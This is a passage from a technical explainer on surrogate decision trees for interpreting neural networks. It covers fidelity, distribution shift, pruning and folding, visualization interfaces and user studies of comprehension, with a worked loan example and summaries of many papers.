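Those trees learned from the correct answers, but the researchers also grew trees that imitated a network. This network received 63 hand-made features, including the count, and the trees agreed with it on 98.9% of new polynomials. The count made up 97.5% of the total feature importance, and the main rule was that no sign changes mean one root, one change means three, and more mean five. These results don't show that the first network, which saw only the coefficients, discovered this rule. The imitated network was given the count, and the study doesn't report how well any tree imitates the first network.

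The trees for Farooq and Iqbal's drones also needed suitable features. With only the drones' 14 raw measurements, trees of depth 15 had a fidelity of 78.2%. Adding spatial features, such as distances to targets and neighbours, raised it to 89.4%. Adding features of the messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features of the task raised it to 97.9%. Together, the added features raised fidelity by almost 20 points at the same depth, while going from depth 15 to 20 raised it by only 0.4 points. If a fidelity curve stays low, the analyst should look for better features before growing a larger tree.

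### When the cases change

Fidelity measured on test cases applies only to cases like them. A bank that opens branches in another region may get applicants with different combinations of income and debt, and the tree may follow the network less closely for these applicants even if neither model has changed.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) measured how closely sets of if-then rules imitated five-layer networks. Such rules work much like the paths of a tree. Each pair of figures below compares the place that supplied the training data with a different place.

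| Task | Fidelity on training data | Fidelity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending on bail, another state | 75% | 59% |
| Finishing school on time, another district | 66% | 51% |
| Diabetes, another county | 79% | 61% |

Some of the drop may not come from the move, because the first column was measured on the same cases used to build the rules. Measuring it on new cases from the original place would be fairer. But the paper's own method, which looks for rules that still match the network after the worst of many small shifts in the inputs, lost much less under the same test. With a separate set of rules for each cluster of similar people, its fidelity fell from 82% to 77% on the bail data and from 84% to 78% on the diabetes data.

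It is hard to predict where fidelity will drop. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and imitated it with a linear model. The linear model's R² with the network was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth, even though the network had been trained on neither tail.

A tree can also disagree with a network because the tree is more accurate. For polynomials of degree four, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub compared networks that saw only coefficients with trees that received the exact formulas from algebra. When they made the coefficients up to ten times larger than in training, the networks' balanced accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. The trees still made no mistakes, so they disagreed with the networks on every case the networks got wrong.

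### Rare disagreements

The loan tree disagrees with the network on 76 applicants. It refuses 49 whom the network approves and approves 27 whom the network refuses. Relying on the tree before applying might wrongly discourage an applicant in the first group and wrongly encourage one in the second. The two numbers are easy to report separately, and a bank that knows what each kind of error costs can weight them.

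Disagreements between a tree and its network often go unnoticed when they are in rare classes. In the polynomial study, the tree disagreed with its network in only 1.1% of cases, but its balanced accuracy was 2.4 points lower (84.6% against 87.0%). With three equally common classes, the difference couldn't exceed 1.1 points, so many of the disagreements must have been in a class that makes up a small part of the data.

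For a controller, small disagreements also accumulate. The drone trees differ from the networks in 2.1% of decisions, and a run can last 200 steps. That makes an average of 4.2 disagreements per drone in a full-length run, and each could in principle lead to a crash. Farooq and Iqbal derive a general limit from this:

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + steps × (1 − fidelity)

The verification program calculated a collision risk of 0.3% for the trees, so the limit on the network's risk is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, or 420%. This limit is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. To guarantee that the network adds at most one percentage point of risk, the fidelity would have to be at least 99.995%.

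The researchers therefore ran the networks 10,000 times and found a collision risk of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. Only 7% of the disagreements had occurred near another drone, where they could cause a collision. Most (68%) were in crowded areas with at least three neighbours within message range. Despite the 97.9% agreement, the trees were a less accurate guide to whether the drones would capture all three targets in time. The calculation for the trees gave a 43.8% chance, while the networks succeeded in 48.2% of runs.

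Disagreements with the network can also make the tree a better controller. The power-grid tree often chose different actions from the network, and it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the network.

### Agreement for other reasons

The power-grid tree also seems to use different information from the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much this affected each model. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the equipment was connected. The connections help determine the loads, and shuffling can give misleading results when features are related. Still, an operator who read the tree would probably conclude that the network relies mainly on connections, when the test suggests it relies mainly on loads.

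Someone can exploit related features on purpose. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then found a set of rules that imitated the model with 98.2% fidelity without mentioning either feature. They showed law students either the model itself or one of several explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading rules.

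An explanation that mentioned race and gender had nearly the same fidelity, 98.9%, but only 10% of its readers trusted the model. Only 41 students took part, divided among four versions, but the difference in trust is too large to dismiss. The 0.7-point difference in fidelity did not show that the other explanation had left out race and gender. Changing only a defendant's race in the input, as in the bank test with missed payments, could reveal the omission.

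### Trees that change with the sample

Trees extracted from the same model can contain different questions, as in the ten trees that Bastani and colleagues compared. Often two questions at the root are almost equally good, and a few cases determine which one the program picks. That choice changes the groups below it, which changes all the later questions.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, deal with this by generating extra cases, as TREPAN does. Before their program accepts a question, it estimates the probability that a fresh sample would lead to a different choice, and generates more cases until this probability is small. For two competing questions, the number of cases it needs is about

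2z²σ² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two questions' scores, σ measures how much that difference varies from case to case, and z is 1.645 if the program allows a 5% risk. With σ at 0.5, the program needs about 13,500 cases if d is 0.01 and about 1.35 million if d is 0.001. When the program compares several questions, it adds up the risks.

They tested the method on random forests, but the test for choosing splits would work for a network too. On artificial data, they extracted a tree from the same forest 100 times. All 100 trees had the same structure when the program could generate up to a million cases per split. With lower limits the structures varied, although the trees agreed with the forest about equally well. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that another sample would give the same tree. On real data from only 836 patients, collected with an 88-question depression questionnaire,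 the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 attempts when the program could generate up to 500,000 cases per split.

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) compares whole trees instead of single questions. The program grows 100 candidate trees, finds the one that best matches the model, and generates more cases until a different structure is unlikely to match better. Two trees count as the same if they test the same features in the same places, even with different thresholds.

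| Data | Most common tree, 1,000 cases | Most common tree, up to 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays | 44% of attempts | 100% of attempts |
| Breast cell samples | 11% of attempts | 94% of attempts |

These trees had a depth of only 3. On the cell samples, the older method's most common tree appeared in 14% of attempts. At depth 7, the new method did not make the trees for the cell samples more stable, because too many different trees matched the forest almost equally well. Nobody has shown this kind of stability in trees nearly as large as the drone trees, which have 1,800 questions each.

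A stable tree can still be wrong about the network. If missed payments predict the network's answers slightly better than overdrafts do, the program will choose missed payments every time when the sample is large enough, even if the network uses only overdrafts. Both methods also keep the original model fixed. If the bank retrains its network on new data, the tree may change again, and generating more cases can't prevent that.

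For a larger tree, the analyst can at least grow it several times from fresh samples and note which questions recur. Questions near the root usually recur most often, because they are chosen using the most cases. If a question appears in only two of ten trees, the analyst should not present it as a fact about the network.

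## Collapsing a tree and showing it to users

An analyst who has chosen a surrogate tree still has to fit it on a screen. The drone trees have about 1,800 questions each, and even a tree with 50 is hard to take in at once. Most programs that display trees therefore let the user fold, or close, branches. The loan tree is small enough to work out exactly what the user loses by folding branches.

### The cost of closing a question

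If the analyst closes the question about income, the 150 applicants with high debt and no missed payments share one box. The network refuses 93 of them (12 with an income above 50,000 and 81 others), so the best single answer for the box is "refuse". Closing the question reduces the tree's agreement with the network from 129 of the 150 applicants (48 approvals and 81 refusals, or 86%) to 93 (62%). Over all 1,000 applicants, fidelity falls from 92.4% to 88.8%.

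Overall fidelity falls by only 3.6 points because the other 850 applicants aren't affected. For the 150 in the box, the displayed answer now differs from the network's more than a third of the time. If the analyst closes everything below the first question, the displayed tree predicts refusal for all 400 applicants with high debt and approval for the other 600, and fidelity is 84.8%.

Pruning makes this loss permanent, while folding only hides it. The folded tree still has a fidelity of 92.4%, but someone who predicts the network's answers from the screen will be right 88.8% of the time. A program that prints "92.4%" above a folded tree is giving the fidelity of a tree the reader can't see, so printing both figures would be better.

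### What a closed node should show

A reader needs to know whether a closed node is worth opening. The table gives the relevant figures for the three nodes below the root that the analyst could close.

| Closed node | Applicants | Single answer | Agreement when closed | Agreement when open | Hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 40% | 400 | Refuse | 83.3% | 92.3% | 340 refuse, 60 approve |
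| Debt ratio above 40%, none missed | 150 | Refuse | 62.0% | 86.0% | 90 refuse, 60 approve |
| Debt ratio not above 40% | 600 | Approve | 85.8% | 92.5% | 500 approve, 100 refuse |

The number of applicants a box describes is the node's coverage. The single answer should come with its own agreement figure, since readers will otherwise assume it is as reliable as the whole tree.

A closed node's agreement with the network when opened matters because a closed node can look just like a leaf that matches the network poorly. The leaf for applicants with lower debt and missed payments agrees with the network in 70% of cases and cannot be opened. The closed node for applicants with high debt and no missed payments agrees in 62% of cases, but opening it raises agreement to 86%.

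Readers can tell from the hidden answers that the tree treats the group's members differently, but not how well it does so. If the hidden branches approved the wrong 60 people, the mix of answers would be the same, but opening the node wouldn't help.

### Choosing what to close

The simplest rule is to close everything below a certain depth. NodePit's *Decision Tree View* describes a display for the data-analysis program KNIME in which the user sets how many levels are open at the start, with 0 showing only the root and 1 adding its children. Printed figures often do the same. The one in the power-grid paper shows three of the tree's 18 levels. This keeps the picture small, but depth is a poor guide to importance. In the loan tree, this rule would hide the income question, which adds 3.6 points of fidelity, before the missed-payments question above it, which adds nothing by itself.

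Another rule is to close nodes that few cases reach. With a minimum of 200 applicants, only the income question closes, and most applicants can still follow their whole path. But the rule hides small groups, which an auditor may be looking for.

If the user is interested in one applicant, the program can collapse every branch outside that applicant's path, as some participants in *EUCA* (2021) requested. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 45%, no missed payments and an income of 38,000, the display would keep three questions open and collapse the 600 applicants with lower debt into one box.

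A program can also cut off a branch at the first node where a single answer is good enough. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) let the user set a minimum fidelity, a minimum coverage and a maximum number of conditions. Their program searches a tree from the root down, stops at the first node on each branch that meets all three requirements, and discards everything below it.

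With a minimum fidelity of 85%, this rule stops at "debt ratio not above 40%" in the loan tree, where "approve" matches the network for 85.8% of the 600 applicants. The collapsed tree therefore doesn't show the 100 of them with missed payments as a separate group, although the network refuses 70 of those 100. On the high-debt side, the rule keeps two groups that the tree refuses, the 250 applicants with missed payments and the 90 with low incomes. The remaining 60 get no answer because agreement in their leaf is only 80%. The result covers 94% of applicants and agrees with the network on 88.9% of those.

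Raising the minimum to 90% makes the program search further down the lower-debt branch, where it keeps the 500 applicants without missed payments and drops the 100 who have missed payments. Agreement rises to 96.0%, but coverage falls to 84%. Yuan and colleagues found the same trade-off on ten real datasets, where coverage dropped noticeably as the minimum approached 90%. The display should show how many cases have no answer.

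### Cost-complexity pruning

The best-known method for pruning by loss of fidelity is cost-complexity pruning, which comes from CART. It puts a price on each leaf, like the λ in the formula for weighing fidelity against size, and removes a branch when its leaves aren't worth their price. For every question in the tree, it calculates

(disagreements if closed − disagreements if open) / (leaves below − 1)

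This is the number of extra disagreements for each leaf removed. CART normally counts errors against the correct answers, but for a surrogate the analyst counts disagreements with the network.

The result for the income question is (57 − 21) / 1 = 36 applicants per leaf. Closing the branch at the missed-payments question above it also adds 36 disagreements but removes two leaves, so the result is (67 − 31) / 2 = 18. The result is (85 − 45) / 1 = 40 for the missed-payments question on the lower-debt side and (418 − 76) / 4 = 85.5 for the root.

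The program removes the branch with the lowest figure, recalculates the rest, and repeats this until only the root is left. Here it first removes the missed-payments question for high debt, along with the income question. The tree changes at the following penalties, expressed as shares of the 1,000 applicants.

| Price of a leaf | Leaves kept | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.018 | 5 | 92.4% |
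| 0.018 to 0.040 | 3 | 88.8% |
| 0.040 to 0.266 | 2 | 84.8% |
| Above 0.266 | 1 | 58.2% |

The tree with four leaves never appears, because its fourth leaf doesn't improve fidelity. If an analyst collapsed only the income question by hand, the missed-payments question would remain with both answers leading to "refuse", and the analyst would then have to remove it.

The analyst can pick from this short list using the cases set aside for choosing the tree's size. A display can also use the list to fold the tree, with a slider that closes the least useful branches first. The user can then reopen them.

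Many programs instead measure the value of a question by impurity, which is lowest when all the cases at a node get the same answer. A common version is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. *Simultaneous Latent Budget Trees for Stratified Classification* (2026) draws longer lines between nodes where a split reduces impurity more, so users can see which branches are weak before cutting them. But impurity and fidelity can differ on which questions matter. Among the applicants with high debt, the missed-payments question reduces impurity from 0.28 to 0.22 without changing fidelity, so a user who closes the income question should close this one too.

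### Pruning on new cases

Pruning can improve a tree's accuracy on new cases, since the lowest questions often reflect chance patterns in the sample. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) used pruning for graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. They trained a network whose internal messages could take only a few values, then replaced each computing part with a small tree. The finished model consists of these trees, so they measured its accuracy rather than its fidelity to the original network.

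Müller and colleagues' pruning program starts with the question that the fewest cases reach and replaces it with a leaf if accuracy stays high enough. They check accuracy on both the training cases and a small separate set, because testing only on the training cases would keep questions that fit chance patterns in them, while the separate set may contain no cases that reach an important branch. Accuracy on the separate set must not fall at all. Accuracy on the training cases may fall, but not below accuracy on the separate set.

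| Task | Questions before | Questions after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a protein is an enzyme | 206 | 9 | 71% | 71% |
| Whether a molecule enters the brain | 366 | 46 | 82% | 83% |
| Whether a molecule causes mutations (large dataset) | 375 | 91 | 75% | 74% |
| Whether a molecule causes mutations (small dataset) | 59 | 18 | 88% | 85% |

On the brain task, pruning with the separate set alone left only 8 questions but lowered accuracy to 79%. The paper calls its method "lossless", but this only means that accuracy doesn't fall on the separate set. Individual answers can change, and as the last row shows, accuracy on new cases can fall too, although results on that task varied a lot. The trees still become much easier to read. For proteins, the final tree only counts how many parts of the molecule have certain structures, and predicts an enzyme if there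 aren't too many.

Users of the accompanying web page can prune the tree further with a slider, in steps of 10% of the remaining questions, and see the accuracy on test cases at each step. This shows the trade-off between size and accuracy well, but the accuracy at the step the user picks is no longer an independent measure, because the user saw the test results before choosing.

### Pruning trees that control machines

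For a controller, the number of cases that reach a question can be a misleading measure of its value, because a question that matters once in a thousand steps may prevent a crash. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) address this by running the tree after each cut. They grew trees of up to 1,024 leaves from networks trained on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and compared three ways of shrinking them. The first limits the depth, the second turns nodes with low impurity into leaves, and the third removes the least visited nodes as long as the reward stays high enough. The program also cleans the tree after each cut.

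The third method limits how far the reward may fall at each step and sets a fixed minimum for the reward. In an invented example, suppose the original tree earns 200, the reward may fall by at most 10 per step, and the minimum is 140. If the current tree earns 180, the next one must earn at least 170. Without the minimum, twenty losses of 10 could reduce the reward to zero. The program removes nodes in batches to save time, because every test requires many runs of the simulation. If removing a batch lowers the reward too much, the program splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes that must stay.

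This method gave the best results on most of the tasks. On pole balancing, it reduced the tree from eight leaves to six in its last step without losing performance. The pattern was less regular on a version of the landing task with continuous controls.

| Leaves | Average reward | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
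| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves earned more than the one with 126. Pruning may have removed harmful branches, but the rewards vary so much between runs that some of the difference could be chance. Either way, an analyst who stopped at the first large drop would have missed the smaller, higher-earning tree.

Ringer and Tokic measured reward, not agreement with the network. On one version of the landing task, the unpruned tree earned a reward of 233 and its network earned 149, so the two can't have been behaving alike. The program also records every cut and its effect on reward, so a reader can see what each branch contributed. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and defer tests with people to later work.

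### Clicking nodes open and closed

*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents an interface that follows most of the advice above. Each node is a pie chart whose size shows how many cases reach it and whose segments show the mix of answers. Pointing at a node shows its number of cases, its fidelity and its rule. Clicking it turns it into a leaf, and the program immediately recalculates the fidelity of the whole tree. One bar shows this fidelity and another shows how much of the original tree is still visible. Users can reopen the nodes they have closed, so this is folding, but the interface shows the loss in fidelity as if they had pruned the tree. To see how much a particular hidden branch adds, users have to open it and watch the fidelity bar.

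Users choose a fidelity with a slider, which cuts the tree to that level. Di Castro and Bertini show how much smaller this can make the tree on a credit-risk dataset, where a neural network is one of the models the trees imitate.

| Maximum depth | Nodes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 291 | 99.3% |
| 14 | 325 | 100% |

Removing more than two thirds of the nodes lowers fidelity by about six points, but the remaining 101 nodes still include 50 questions. The perfect score in the last row would probably be lower for new applicants, because the paper doesn't mention separate test cases.

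The user study had five participants with extensive machine learning experience. They first practised on a small dataset of flowers, where they read all the rules correctly, and then explored the credit data. Two of them spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about how features related to the answers. Another used the pie charts to spot unusual cases. This suggests that experts can use the interface, but the study had no comparison group and did not test whether closing nodes helped anyone understand the model.

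More recent displays use the same operation. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) grows a tree that separates programs written by different language models, using questions such as whether the code contains the word "try". Users click to open and close branches, which the paper calls "progressive disclosure", a designers' term for showing details only on request. They can also remove a word, and the tree rebuilds without it. This is a useful test for a surrogate too, because it shows whether another feature can replace the removed one.

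*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) fades the branches that a user has filtered out instead of hiding them. The outline of the whole tree stays visible, so readers are less likely to mistake part of the tree for all of it. But faded branches take up as much room as unfaded ones, so fading suits trees that already fit on the screen.

Image networks need an extra step because their features have no names. In *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Lin and colleagues grow a tree on features from inside the network and display it in a system called CNN2DT, which shows how the images flow through the branches. To name a feature, the program compares the area of a picture where the feature is active with areas that people have labelled, such as "eye" or "muzzle". It divides the overlap by the total area that the two cover and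 picks the label with the highest result. According to the slides, some features match several labels and others have no clear meaning. For a network that classified small photographs with 89.5% accuracy, the tree's fidelity was 75%, which means that its prediction differed from the network's for one picture in four.

### Rules arranged by feature

In an ordinary tree diagram, questions about the same feature may be scattered over many branches, some of which may be closed, so a reader who wants to know how the network uses income has to search for them. Yuan and colleagues' interface, SuRE, gives each feature its own column and each level of the tree its own row, so all the questions about income are in one column.

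The program grows 100 trees that imitate the model and cuts each one as described above. From the resulting pool of rules, it repeatedly picks the one that covers the most cases not yet covered, and then joins rules that begin with the same conditions. The structure shown to users isn't quite a decision tree, because one case can match several rules or none, but its rules are short. On datasets with two possible answers, rules of at most two conditions usually covered nearly all the cases, while a single surrogate tree needed longer paths to do the same. When both methods had to keep their rules short, the single tree generally needed fewer rules but covered fewer cases.

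Yuan and colleagues tested the display on 24 students with experience of machine learning. The students answered ten questions, such as which node covers the fewest applications, and each question got at least 22 correct answers. People can therefore learn to read the diagram quickly. But the questions were about what was on the screen, and nobody had to predict what the model would do with a new case.

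A second study tells us more about how people use such tools. Seven practitioners from a banking company explored a model of loan defaults for up to two hours, thinking aloud. They almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, even when longer rules were on the screen. If this is typical, opening a tree to a depth of ten gives readers much more than they will use. The practitioners also kept switching between the diagram and two plain lists of rules, and often wanted to change a threshold to see what would happen, which SuRE didn't allow.

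*Editable XAI* (2026) lets users write or change a tree, which the program then turns into a neural network. The network has the same structure as the tree and two units in its first layer for each question. Users can therefore correct the model as well as read it. But once they edit the tree, it describes the network they want rather than the original one.

### Replacing the branches with a vote

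Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *DeforestVis*, avoid deep branches altogether. Their surrogate is a set of trees with one question each, called stumps, which vote on the answer. A program adds the stumps one at a time and makes each new one concentrate on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. A stump's vote has the weight

log((1 − error) / error)

so a stump that is wrong in 10% of the weighted cases counts as much as two that are wrong in 25%, and one that is wrong half the time doesn't count at all.

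The user chooses a point on a plot of fidelity against the number of stumps. For a model that classifies breast tumours, three stumps matched over 97% of the model's answers on the training cases, and 11 matched all of them. For a diabetes model, eight stumps matched just over 90%. The user can also round the thresholds to fewer decimals, or move a threshold and see which cases then fall on the other side of it.

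A weighted vote can sometimes express a tree very compactly. In the loan example, an applicant could get two points for having no missed payments, one for a debt ratio not above 40% and one for an income above 50,000. Approving everyone with at least three points matches the loan tree for every possible applicant. But an applicant with low debt and no missed payments can follow the tree without thinking about income, while a vote normally depends on all its stumps. Some trees, such as one for parity, can't be written as a weighted vote of this kind.

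Five experts tried DeforestVis in interviews of about 90 minutes. They liked it, especially the plot for choosing the number of stumps, but two mentioned a steep learning curve. The interviews had no set task, so the results are opinions, not measurements. The experts examined a type of model designed to be fairly readable, not a neural network, and such a model may be easier to imitate with a few stumps.

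### Showing where two models differ

Sometimes the user already knows one model and only wants to see what has changed. If the bank retrains its network, separate surrogate trees for the old and new networks may look completely different even where the networks agree. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues grow a joint tree instead. Both models share the questions at the top. The tree divides into a separate branch for each model when at least one model's answers are all the same, or when one more question could separate them perfectly. The user can leave the shared part folded and open only the places where the two branches give different answers.

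Haldar and colleagues count rules to measure readability and check the rules against the models' real disagreements. With a maximum depth of 6, describing the models' differences took an average of 21 rules with joint trees, compared with 337 with separate surrogate trees. When a rule predicted a disagreement, it was right about as often with either method, but the joint trees missed more disagreements.

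The results behind this average vary widely between tasks. For a neural network and another model that predicted incomes, the joint tree found 88% of the disagreements with 18 rules, while the separate trees used 70 rules to find as many. For a network and a random forest that classified waveforms and differed in only 11% of cases, the joint tree found 2% of the disagreements and the separate trees found 32%. An empty or very short list of differences is therefore not evidence that two models agree. The analyst should also print how often they disagree, which only requires running both on the same cases.

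In one example, advertisers had changed a model to correct its bias towards predicting too many purchases by people who didn't own their homes. The joint tree showed that the new model predicted purchases for some people in this group, outside the ages of 25 to 34, for whom the old model had not. An ordinary tree of the new model would have shown these predictions but not that they were new.

### Reading the whole tree

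Folding reduces how much of a tree is on the screen at once, but not how much someone has to read to know the whole tree. A reader who sees only the first loan question still has to open the other three to learn all five answers. A display that shows three levels fits at most seven questions, so reading all of a drone tree with 1,800 questions would take at least 258 screens, and the reader would have to remember how the screens fit together. Pruning does shorten the reading, but it usually lowers fidelity.

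A refused applicant needs to read only one path through the tree, which has at most 15 questions in a tree the size of the drone one. A program can often shorten the path by combining questions about the same feature. For example, if one step requires a debt ratio above 40% and a later step requires one no higher than 55%, the rule needs only the range from 40% to 55%. The rule table in Di Castro and Bertini's interface shows such ranges. Two applicants who want to know why they got different decisions need to compare their paths only from the question where the paths split.

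The program should show the network's own answer beside the path so that the applicant can see whether the two match. Keeping the neighbouring leaves expanded, with their agreement figures, also helps the applicant judge how far to trust the tree about what would have changed the result.

A single path is less useful to a regulator or developer who is looking for faults without a particular case in mind. Folding can help them decide where to start if the display ranks closed branches by the number of disagreements between the tree and the network, much as TREPAN ranks leaves. But a fault that the tree copies from the network causes no disagreement, so to find it they have to read the rules, including those in low-ranked branches.

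## Testing whether people understand the network better

A computer can measure fidelity without anyone reading the tree. To find out whether the tree helps people understand the network, researchers have to give people the tree, set them a task and score the results.

### What a test can measure

The most direct task is to predict the network's answer to a new case. In the loan example, someone who applies the five-leaf tree without a mistake will predict correctly for 92.4% of applicants, and someone who always says "approve" will do so for 58.2%. Participants' scores mean little without these two figures. A score of 75% would be poor with this tree, but close to the maximum with a tree that agrees with its network in 78% of cases.

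Participants can also study the explanation and decide whether the network got a case wrong, as a loan officer who could overrule it would have to.

Researchers can also ask people what would change an answer. The scores can depend on whether the researchers mark the replies against the tree or against the network. If the loan tree splits on missed payments but the network relies on overdrafts, a reply can be right about the tree and wrong about the network.

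A test of reliance measures how often people adopt the network's answer when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. A doctor who accepts 90% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones is following the network almost regardless of whether it is right. In many studies, researchers also ask people which explanation they prefer, trust or find easy to understand.

### Liking and trusting an explanation

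People's opinions of an explanation are easy to collect, but they often don't match how well people perform with it. The eight people in the LIMEtree pilot study answered more questions correctly with the explanation they found harder. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, law students were willing to use a biased model after seeing a set of rules that hid its use of race and gender.

*EUCA* describes interviews with 32 adults who had no technical knowledge of AI. They looked at cards with mock explanations of four AI systems, including one that predicted diabetes. Participants chose bar charts of feature importance on 143 of 248 occasions. All of them understood feature importance at once, but some drew the wrong conclusion from it. One participant noticed that body weight had a longer bar than exercise and decided to focus on changing their diet. The bars show what the model's prediction depends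 on, which isn't necessarily what would prevent diabetes.

Wan and colleagues asked people which of two models they would trust as an expert, based only on the models' explanations. The neural-backed tree came with its path, such as "animal, mammal, cat", and the ordinary network came with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Both models had given the same answer for every picture. Of the 374 people who picked one of the two, 65.9% picked the tree. The share was higher, at 73.5%, for pictures that both models had misclassified. Both figures leave out people who trusted neither model.

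In another survey, Wan and colleagues measured how people used the models' answers. They blurred photographs so heavily that people identified them correctly in only 163 of 600 responses. They then showed the photographs with the answers and explanations of both models, which always disagreed. Each model was right in 30% of the examples, and both were wrong in the remaining 40%. Correct responses rose to 255. People gave the tree's answer 312 times (52%) and the ordinary network's 167 times (28%).

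Wan and colleagues interpret the 52% as a sign of greater trust in the tree, but it could equally be a sign of over-reliance. If every example received the same number of responses, the tree was right for only 180 of the 600 responses, so people must have followed it to a wrong answer at least 132 times. The rise in correct responses might not be due to the explanations either, because participants also saw the models' answers, which alone might have helped them just as much. A better test would show one group the answers without explanations and report how often each group followed a model when it was right and when it was wrong.

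### Trees, tables and rules

Other formats can be easier to understand than trees, despite trees' reputation for being easy to read. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with if-then rules and with decision tables, which are grids in which each case matches exactly one entry. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports that the results favoured the tables.

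The table of the loan tree's five leaves is close to this format, since each applicant fits exactly one row. An analyst with a small tree could give readers both the tree and a table. The ranking may differ for people who already know how to read trees, and it doesn't mean that trees are worse than rules. Bastani and colleagues' participants did better with a tree than with a shorter list of rules. In an earlier study that Piltaver and colleagues cite, 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than rules, though the study recorded only their opinions.

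### What slows readers down

Researchers usually measure a tree's comprehensibility by its size because counting leaves is easier than testing people. To check how well this works, Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. Of the 69 people, 52 completed the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists.

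| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say what would have to change for the animal to belong to another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Readers slowed down most when the answer lay deep in the tree. Piltaver and colleagues define question depth as the depth of the deepest leaf someone needs to answer the question. When people classified animals, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons between questions that differed only in depth. The number of leaves also mattered, but less, and hardly at all when the answer was near the root. It had more influence on the last two tasks, where people had to look at more of the tree. These results support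 Lipton's distinction between following one case and understanding a whole model.

Participants also rated how comprehensible 11 of the trees were. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. So the number of leaves is a very good guide to how difficult people think a small tree is. A formula that takes the cases into account did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.94. It counts the branches available at each question on the way to a leaf, adds them up, and averages the totals over all cases:

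Σ_ℓ (share of cases in leaf ℓ) × (sum of branches at the questions on its path)

If every question has two branches, this is twice the average number of questions per case, the quantity that tree regularization penalises. For the loan tree, it is 2 × 2.15 = 4.3.

These results may not hold for a tree with hundreds of leaves. The animals may also have made the classification task too easy, because someone who reads "feathers: yes" can answer "bird" without consulting the tree. Piltaver and colleagues chose a familiar subject so that differences in knowledge wouldn't distort the results.

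Experience made a large difference on the harder tasks. Experts correctly identified what would have to change 96% of the time, and students 83%. On unusual properties, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. Tests of tree displays on machine-learning experts therefore probably overestimate how well other people would do, especially since these students had all taken at least an introductory course in data mining.

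People also took longer and made more mistakes when a statement contained a negation, which had a larger effect than question depth or the number of leaves. In side-by-side comparisons, they rated a tree with meaningful names above one with meaningless names by an average of 1.54 points on a scale that runs to 3. They rated a tree with 4 leaves above one with 10 by only slightly more, 1.92 points.

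### Familiar concepts in the questions

If wording matters this much, a program could build trees from concepts that people know. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) modified TREPAN to do this. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, uses an ontology, which is a formal description of a field's concepts and of which ones are special cases of others. They assumed that people find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones.

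TREPAN gives each possible question a score for how well it separates the network's answers. Trepan Reloaded multiplies this score by

log(number of concepts at or below the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In the paper's small example, the ontology has 13 concepts. "Loan applicant" covers 2 of them, so a question about it would keep log 2 / log 13 = 27% of its score. A question about "Entity", which covers 12, would keep nearly all of its score. A feature that isn't in the ontology gets a score of zero, so the tree can't use it.

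Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network to decide on loans and another to diagnose heart disease. From each network they extracted six trees, with and without the ontology, in three sizes of up to 30 questions. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 47 of them had some familiarity with decision trees. They had four tasks. They classified a case, judged whether a statement about the tree was true (for instance, that education can affect the decision for a woman), compared two trees for ease of understanding, and said what someone could do to get a different decision. The comparison had no correct answer. These are the results for the other three tasks:

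| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Time, TREPAN | Time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
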